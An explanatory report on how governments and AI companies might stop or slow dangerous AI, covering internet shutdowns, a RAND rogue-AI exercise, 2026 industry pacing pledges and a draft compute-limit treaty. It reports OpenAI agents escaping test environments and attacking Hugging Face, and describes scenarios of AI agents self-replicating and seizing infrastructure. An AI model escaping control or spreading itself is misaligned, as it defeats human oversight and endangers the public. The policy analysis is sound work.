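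He was somewhat more hopeful about AI tools, though he stressed that they are highly speculative. One kind would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs, and another would search for the system and delete it. The second kind would have an advantage because its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to use whatever machines it could find. But a tool independent enough to succeed might also escape from its makers, leaving them with two rogue systems. Strict limits might keep it under control but make it too weak to help.

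Shutting down the internet would fail mostly because too many people run it. Vermeer counts about 200,000 separately managed networks, more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Satellites provide further routes, and large companies have private links that bypass the public exchanges. A small group of very large carriers connects most of the other networks, but most of those carriers are probably outside the United States. Unplugging the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government. Even then, some traffic would probably still get through by other routes.

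The nearest thing to a chokepoint is the internet's directory, which converts names such as website addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run its top level, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But computers all over the world keep copies of parts of the directory, and a capable AI system might not need it, since software can store the long numbers that people use names to avoid remembering.

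Successfully shutting down the internet would still leave every existing copy of an AI system running. The copies would find it harder to spread or work together, but people would have to find and delete them without the internet. The same is true of a downloaded model, which needs a connection only while it is being downloaded.

Vermeer's method makes the prospects look somewhat worse than they might be, because he ruled out anything that required long negotiations with other countries. He also left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. If governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, they could all take such measures at the same time, each on its own territory. He thought this more promising than one country acting against the whole world. The lack of good options also led him to stress prevention.

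### Iran switches off its own part

Iran's government, like Egypt's in 2011, was able to switch off its country's part of the internet, and did so twice in the first half of 2026. After protests began on 28 December 2025, the authorities slowed connections and cut off particular areas. When the protests grew sharply on 8 January, the authorities imposed a far more complete shutdown (Filterwatch, *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran’s 2026 Shutdown*, 2026), which lasted about 20 days. A second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and access started to return only on 26 May, after 88 days (Filterwatch, *The Illusion of Reconnection*, 2026). Together the shutdowns covered about 108 of the year's first 146 days.

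During the second shutdown, access to the global internet stayed at about 1 per cent of its pre-war level, according to SBS (2026), citing the monitoring group NetBlocks. NetBlocks called it the longest nationwide outage any country had experienced. A slow domestic network still provided a few basic services and state-controlled news and messaging. The government could sustain the shutdown more easily because some of what people needed every day still worked.

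Iran's network also remained visible from abroad. The Internet Society (2026) noted at the start of the January blackout that Iranian operators were still announcing their routes, although devices in the country had stopped responding. Cloudflare (2026) found that most of Iran's older-style addresses stayed in the global routing tables throughout both shutdowns, even though the traffic disappeared. It inferred that the authorities were filtering traffic or admitting only approved users, which would have let them choose who stayed online.

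Some people could pay for access. *The price of access* describes how the war turned Iran's internet into a system of tiers, with better connections for people who had money or the right status. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), by internet monitors at Georgia Tech, also describes these tiers as becoming normal. An exemption on the ARPANET lost its value as other sites left the old protocol, but an exemption in Iran became more valuable because nearly everyone else was offline. People therefore had good reason to seek exemptions, and officials could sell them.

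In *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), the Iranian fact-checking site Factnameh put the cost of a shutdown at about $41 million a day, based on the digital economy being 4 per cent of a daily national output of $1,016 million. Fox News (2026) reported an estimate of $1.56 million an hour for the January shutdown, or about $37 million a day. At Factnameh's rate, 108 days would cost $4.4 billion. This assumes, too pessimistically, that the whole digital economy stopped, but it leaves out losses in other industries. In a country of roughly 90 million people, many who worked online lost their incomes, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Two days after access began to return, about 86 per cent of the country's connectivity was back, but traffic was only about 40 per cent of its earlier level.

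Iran's government was willing to bear these costs, or make its citizens bear them, because it wanted to control what they could say and read. Cutting off 99 per cent of access served that purpose nearly as well as cutting off all of it. But the remaining 1 per cent could be enough for an AI system, because a single ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second could carry the compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro out of the country in about 31 hours.

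### Officials who don't know whom to blame

A government able to order a shutdown must still decide when to do so. Somani and colleagues at RAND found in 2025 that no one had set clear thresholds, and that AI companies' safety plans did not specify when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, examined how officials might decide without such thresholds. The researchers ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, with groups of 11 to 14 people playing the US president's senior national security advisers.

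Each two-hour exercise began with a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening abroad, and nobody knew who was responsible. After the players recommended a response, the scenario moved forward a week, and they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

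Before they knew this, the players disagreed about what to do because they disagreed about the culprit. If China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and they would want to move forces to deter China from acting around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could rule out the response they would later need.

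Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the AI system may keep copying itself. If it has 100 copies when the attack begins and the number doubles every day, it will have 12,800 after the week that the scenario allows for finding the culprit. The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

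Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do so on a large scale. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or what else would fail if they turned those machines off. Private companies owned most of the equipment, and some of it came from foreign manufacturers, who would also have to cooperate. Some players suggested building physical off switches into robots and vehicles, since an attacker who controlled a machine's software might disable any switch that relied on it. One group pointed out that the rogue system would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that everyone needed to coordinate the shutdown.

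Two groups could not agree on what to tell the public. Some players thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others worried that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise can't be used to estimate how likely such a crisis is, and its designers deliberately made this one severe. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former members of the government, and 11 of those were in a single run. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. But all four groups had the same problems with attribution and shutdown despite their very different memberships, so those results probably don't depend on who took part.

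All four groups also concluded that they would need China's cooperation against a rogue AI, and wanted a private channel to Beijing. They thought the two governments should set up the channel before a crisis, while each could still be fairly sure that the other was not attacking it.

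## The AI companies' attempt to slow down together in 2026

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a dangerous model is easiest to stop before anyone has trained it. Only a few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable models. On 12 September 2026, the heads of four of them said within hours of each other that AI development should slow down. They called this pacing, meaning deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In early December, two of the four still disagreed about how to measure progress and when to slow down.

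### A pause nobody took and a promise withdrawn

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading company stopped.

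Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a six-month pause made little sense in 2023. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) compares looking for the dangers of AI in that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models were too weak to deceive anybody or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time.

Anthropic had promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, whatever its competitors were doing, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. It reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. In June it said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that rivals would race ahead of any company that stopped alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls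 for global freeze in AI development* (2026).

Anthropic's refusal to stop alone would make sense in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if others stopped too. But dropping the promise made coordination slightly harder, because a rival deciding whether to slow down could no longer count on Anthropic to stop first.

### What the employees asked for

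In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate much of AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

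The companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing the whole industry, because the world had no way to do so even if everybody wanted to. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement helped create common knowledge. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. This matters a lot in an assurance game. A thousand researchers may each want to slow down but press on because they believe that people at other companies don't want to. A public list of names corrects that mistake in a way that private conversations can't. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

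The employees' signatures don't bind their employers, and some of the signatories were pessimistic. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

### Nine hours on a Saturday

Amodei published his essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had attacked Hugging Face during a test. This alarmed him, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

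Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with an employee's access who would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei hoped this would add a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, though he said progress would "still seem fast".

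The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI called independent evaluators a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", as quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly. But four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was split over whether to coordinate at all.

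These endorsements committed the companies to much less than the headlines suggested.

| Proposal | Who would act | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Nothing: Anthropic promised this alone |
| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI | Nothing stated: Altman promised to match Anthropic |
| Shared standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries | Each other's agreement and, for some forms, government support |
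| Coordination with authoritarian states | Governments | Those states' agreement and a way to verify compliance |
| A slower pace in general | Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it | They named no amount and no date |

Letting evaluators in was the only step any of the four companies promised to take on its own, and a company can do that without slowing its AI development. Every measure that would slow a company down depended on somebody else. This order makes some sense, because companies need a way to verify a slowdown before they can rely on one, but it also meant that all four could keep their promises without slowing down.

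Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that in theory any of the companies could have slowed down at any time. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record share listings, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it worked on safety. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested to Huamani and Chan that the industry might judge success as airlines do, by arriving on time without crashing. This comparison leaves out the risk that an AI company could lose its whole market to a competitor that arrives first, which airlines do not face.

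### Washington and Beijing

The US government could have made all the American developers slow down together. In June it had made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, and a common limit would have removed each company's fear of slowing alone. But President Trump opposed the idea. Two days after the essay appeared, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He also thought slowing down would threaten America's lead over China, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. He softened a little in November, telling Reuters he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

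His administration did take two smaller steps. It issued the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The players in RAND's exercise wanted a hotline of this kind, which could prevent one government from blaming the other for an accident. A hotline helps much less with a slowdown, because a government that was secretly speeding up would be unlikely to disclose it.

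Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls on AI chips. The two aims support each other from an American point of view, because companies that are well ahead can slow down with less risk of losing their lead. China may see them differently, because a country that is behind has less to gain from slowing and less reason to trust a proposal that comes with chip controls. It would also stay behind for longer if both sides slowed by the same proportion.

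On 6 December Amodei went further and supported a pause, if it was global and verifiable and included China. He said the American industry should not pause otherwise. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Beijing had responded publicly by 8 December, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026).

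Less than a week earlier, Amodei had called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because one of his main objections was that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and a pause that verifiably included China would largely remove that objection. He would be in an assurance game with China, willing to stop if China did. But his other objection, that a pause would delay the benefits of AI, would still apply.

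### When slowing down together is collusion

On 18 September, six days after the endorsements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which they said would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

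American competition law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The best-known example is price fixing, but companies also compete by improving their products. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a model that competition would have improved in March. If the companies agree to hold the improvement back until September, the subscriber pays $120 for six months of a worse product, which an antitrust lawyer would see as similar to a price rise.

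Companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. An agreement to delay dangerous technology has a better purpose, but the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in 1978. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

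A company that slows down by itself doesn't break antitrust law. The plaintiffs say they don't object to that, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The case therefore depends on whether the companies made an agreement. The plaintiffs point to Amodei's essay and the three replies on the same day, and trace the coordination back to the employees' statement in July. The companies could answer that four executives expressed similar opinions in public. The executives set no rate, date or penalty, and although this vagueness made their endorsements weak as a slowdown, it may help the companies in court.

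An enforceable contract is one of Schelling's ways out of a prisoner's dilemma, but antitrust law discourages the companies from signing one. Competitors who do so without the government's support risk breaking the law, and the more precise and enforceable the contract is, the more it looks like a cartel agreement.

Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay, where he wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, thinks private deals are the danger, and said that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled its safety through self-serving agreements. The plaintiffs and Amodei might both accept a limit set by Congress.

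### A delay and a speed limit

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which proposed principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also regulate the pace of frontier AI development and limit how fast AI systems could improve AI.

凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report whose headline means "I really hope Google crushes them", explains the speed limit Amodei proposes. AI systems already write much of the code that AI companies use in research. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people needing to take part or understand what is happening. He thinks models cannot do this yet but may soon. Under his proposal, companies could not use a markedly more capable new model to improve future frontier models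 for its first 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend the wait.

Anthropic began by imposing a 14-day wait on itself. The wait would hardly affect a company that takes six months to produce each generation of models, because 14 days is about 8 per cent of that time and older models can keep helping in the meantime. It would matter if AI made the cycle much shorter. A chain of models that each built the next could run through at most 26 generations in a year with a 14-day wait, compared with four with a 90-day wait.

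Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If Anthropic's closest rival was three months behind, the delay could use up half of Anthropic's lead. The company will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (2026).

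Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks of progress, because it can keep improving its existing models while it waits, and the run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers have learned by then. On the other hand, RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

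Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, having dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that the stock market punishes any company that slows down.

Anthropic's delay of its next Claude model is the clearest case of a leading developer giving something up before its rivals had agreed to do the same. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the others to follow. Within hours, OpenAI published its own plan, with two safety principles for the whole industry.

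### Measuring the speed

The companies need a common measure of speed to agree on a speed limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

The model reads a passage and, before each token (word or fragment of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., p_N, its perplexity is

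exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N)/N).

A model that always gave the right token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gave it a one-in-five chance would have a perplexity of 5. The average inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is called the loss, and companies already track it during training.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and can be measured on unreleased models. It also changes smoothly, so it can provide a warning before a model suddenly gains a new ability. But two companies can compare their figures only if they test their models on the same text and neither has trained on it. Another limitation is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, usually at the end of pretraining. Companies then train their models further to carry out long tasks, and much of what worried Amodei about the OpenAI agents was what they did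 on such a task. A company could therefore obey a limit on perplexity and put its effort into this later training.

Whether a company appears to be progressing too fast can depend on how progress is measured. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). It also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A rule limiting each company to three times its earlier pace would therefore require OpenAI, but not Anthropic, to slow down. However, the two figures measure different things over different periods, so they can't be used to determine which company is progressing faster.

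By 8 December OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing data on how fast their models were improving. They disagreed about the unit of measurement and the threshold for slowing down, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) and Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). Each company has an interest in a measure that makes its own progress look slow. The governments that limited CFCs had an easier task because they could count tonnes and compare them with a fixed baseline year, 1986.

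### Did anybody slow down?

OpenAI had already slowed parts of its work before Amodei's first essay. On 20 July it found that AI agents had broken into its research infrastructure. It closed the service that ran its training environments until it had added restrictions. It also suspended, for about two weeks, one kind of training on the latest models meant for release. In August it found early signs that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. The following week it cut the computing power for Astra-class models by a further 59.2 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026).

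OpenAI slowed down the model it was worried about but gave other models 17.2 per cent more computing power that week, which made up for about 85 per cent of the cut. These figures imply that its total for all models fell by only about 2 per cent. Fortune reported that in late September the company said agents had again escaped a secure environment and that it was pausing training for a second time.

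Companies kept releasing new models after the September endorsements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. These releases are poor evidence of broken promises, because training and testing a model take months and much of the work on them probably came before September. For the same reason, Anthropic's delay may not affect what customers can buy until well into 2027.

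For a study of the company, Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let them interview staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation, and its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research. It found no bottleneck holding the company back.

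The doubling may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and METR's team disagreed about some of the estimates. The study compared one year with the previous one, and less than two months of the later year came after Amodei's essay. It shows that Anthropic was accelerating when its chief executive called for restraint, but not whether the company slowed down afterwards.

Even perfect data on progress would not show whether a company had kept its word to slow down, because no company said how fast it would go. Suppose two companies were both improving at twice last year's pace in September. With AI doing more of its research, the first would have reached three times last year's pace by December, but it held itself to 2.5. The second made no effort to slow down, but its research ran into trouble and its pace fell to 1.5. To an outsider, the first company would seem to have broken its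 word and the second to have kept it. If both had agreed in September not to exceed twice last year's pace, outsiders could tell that only the first was in breach, without guessing at either company's intentions.

Specific promises are much easier to check. An evaluator inside Anthropic can see whether a pretraining run started before January, or whether a new model worked on its successor during its first 14 days. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. Other companies might want to hear from them because METR's study found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much progress was accelerating. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's findings, which limited what METR could publish about the speed of progress. Rivals deciding whether to slow down would need to see such figures, which are the ones a company has the strongest commercial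 reason to hide.

Google and SpaceXAI made no comparable promise, so it would be unfair to accuse them of defecting. There is good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic each held back particular models for a few weeks, but none so far that the industry as a whole has slowed.

### Who should decide

Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition for customers and investment makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objected to letting the industry regulate itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position favors the leader. Some readers of the November essays were harsher. One, quoted by 凤凰网, accused Anthropic of wanting a federal charter like a bank's, and both companies of wanting protection before they had to compete with Google, open models and China.

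Amodei's proposal counts somewhat against this suspicion. A company trying to protect itself would normally want one federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both points but attacked his wider strategy. Amodei believes that a successful, careful company makes others copy its safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic also draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate".

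On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported. The organisers also cited the commitments Anthropic had dropped in February. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed the statement, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

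Twelve days later, in his second essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that it would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The six-week delay gives this some support. But the delay is far weaker than the promise Anthropic dropped in February, because the company alone decides when the delay ends and what would count as a reason to stop.

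### Is it as hard as they say?

Nearly everyone involved assumed that slowing down alone would be a sacrifice. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had disputed this in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), arguing that people call AI an arms race without checking whether the payoffs match those of one. In an ordinary arms race, the winner gets to dominate the loser. But if AI may kill whoever builds it, winning could be as bad as losing, and a company that believes this has a selfish reason to slow down.

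Whether she is right depends partly on how much a company would lose in a disaster. Suppose that being first is worth 10 units to the company, and that sprinting to get there adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a disaster. If the company would lose 100 units in a disaster, sprinting adds an expected loss of 5, and the company should sprint. If it would lose 300, sprinting adds an expected loss of 15, and the company should slow down even if nobody else does.

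In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They can all get there by walking carefully, but one of them may think somebody else is about to run and that it would be better to run first. She also doubted that countries always pursue whatever makes them more competitive. Her examples included human cloning and the genetic modification of people, which few countries have pursued although no treaty binds them all.

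The events of 2026 give her argument some support. OpenAI restricted Astra when it became worried about the model, and Anthropic delayed pretraining without waiting for a rival's promise. Neither company acted as though every lost week were a disaster. But cloning offers no quick commercial advantage comparable to that of a better AI model, and each pause was short enough that the company could expect to remain competitive.

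Grace and the companies disagree partly about how dangerous a sprint would be. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Someone who believes this about their own company but not its competitors may see sprinting as the safe choice, because a careful company is less likely to cause a disaster. Several companies can believe this about themselves, but they can't all be right.

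## A proposed treaty to halt dangerous AI development

Under a treaty, every company would have to stop, so governments would not have to judge which company is careful enough to continue. A year before Amodei offered conditional support for a global pause, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contained the full text of such an agreement, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each.

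The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and accept that the political will for such a treaty did not exist when they wrote.

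### What the draft forbids and what it allows

The draft's main limit is on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose a maximum of 10^24 operations (a million billion billion). Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many.

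| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Training a model with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Only with approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training a model with fewer than 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a registered and monitored facility |
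| Running existing models | Legal, but large clusters need monitoring |

The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. They would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the threshold for the ban.

Limiting computation would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount. The draft therefore also restricts research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, allows training across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes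 information about building atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private company discovers it.

People could keep using existing models. Companies could also keep developing specialised systems, such as driverless cars and tools for medical diagnosis, and the treaty's technical body could let some of these projects exceed the training limits.

Letting people run existing models seemed safe in August 2025, when it was not obvious that those models could do much to help build superintelligence. It looks riskier now that METR thinks AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI can do a substantial part of AI development, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive checks. A treaty signed in 2027 would need rules on running models, which the 2025 draft mostly lacks.

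### The two countries that have to join first

Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Raschka's figure for the leading Chinese open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months. If both countries stopped, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. The draft treaty therefore starts with the United States and China and then tries to bring in all other countries.

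The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could add members later and would decide everything by consensus. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, is an awkward case because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under its present status, but lets International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

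Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could still rent computing power in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. In a reply to critics, MIRI adds a ban on importing AI services from non-members and rewards for joining, such as access to the members' supervised computers. These measures resemble the trade rules of the Montreal Protocol.

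MIRI accepts that countries outside the treaty could still cause problems. If even a few leading researchers moved to one of them, its AI programme could benefit disproportionately. The draft's research ban would therefore apply to members' citizens even when they are abroad. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to recruit.

The draft's appendix describes one way to reach the full treaty in stages. In the first stage, the two governments promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids, banks and hospitals. In the second, they set up secure communications, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them in the third stage, and the treaty takes effect in the fourth. Two further stages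 are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. The hotline that the White House announced in September 2026 would fit the second stage, but neither government has agreed to the later ones.

### Why chips are the chokepoint

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the fast memory that the chips need. China is building its own supply chain, and Huawei's chips can already run a leading open-weight model. Restricting the chip supply would therefore work much better if China joined the treaty.

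Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site that size needs substations and transmission lines, and its waste heat is visible to satellites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

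The draft's appendix sets a deadline for finding clusters of each size.

| Size of cluster (in H100s) | Time needed to reach the 10^24 limit | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls just before the cluster could break the limit, except for the very largest clusters, which are the easiest to find. The treaty's main text gives governments 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip threshold into a registered facility, but according to the appendix, finding the smallest ones would take two years.

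A simpler plan would be to stop making AI chips altogether. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* calls this a chip production moratorium and points out that rival states could easily verify it for themselves, since a closed factory stops using electricity. Nobody would have to look inside a data centre. But a moratorium would leave existing chips running, so it would be less effective the later it began. The same paper forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in the two years after 2025.

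### Looking inside the data centre

Under the draft, a registered data centre would be allowed to run old models but not train large new ones, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart. One method is to account for the chips' time. The operator declares what the chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of that work to see whether they get the same results.

This requires very complete records. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a training run that reaches the 10^24 limit takes about 281,000 of them, or 4 per cent. Inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the month's chip-hours to rule out a breach. If a cheat could spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to account for 99.7 per cent of the year's chip-hours. They would also have to repeat the work in a place that both governments trusted not to leak secrets.

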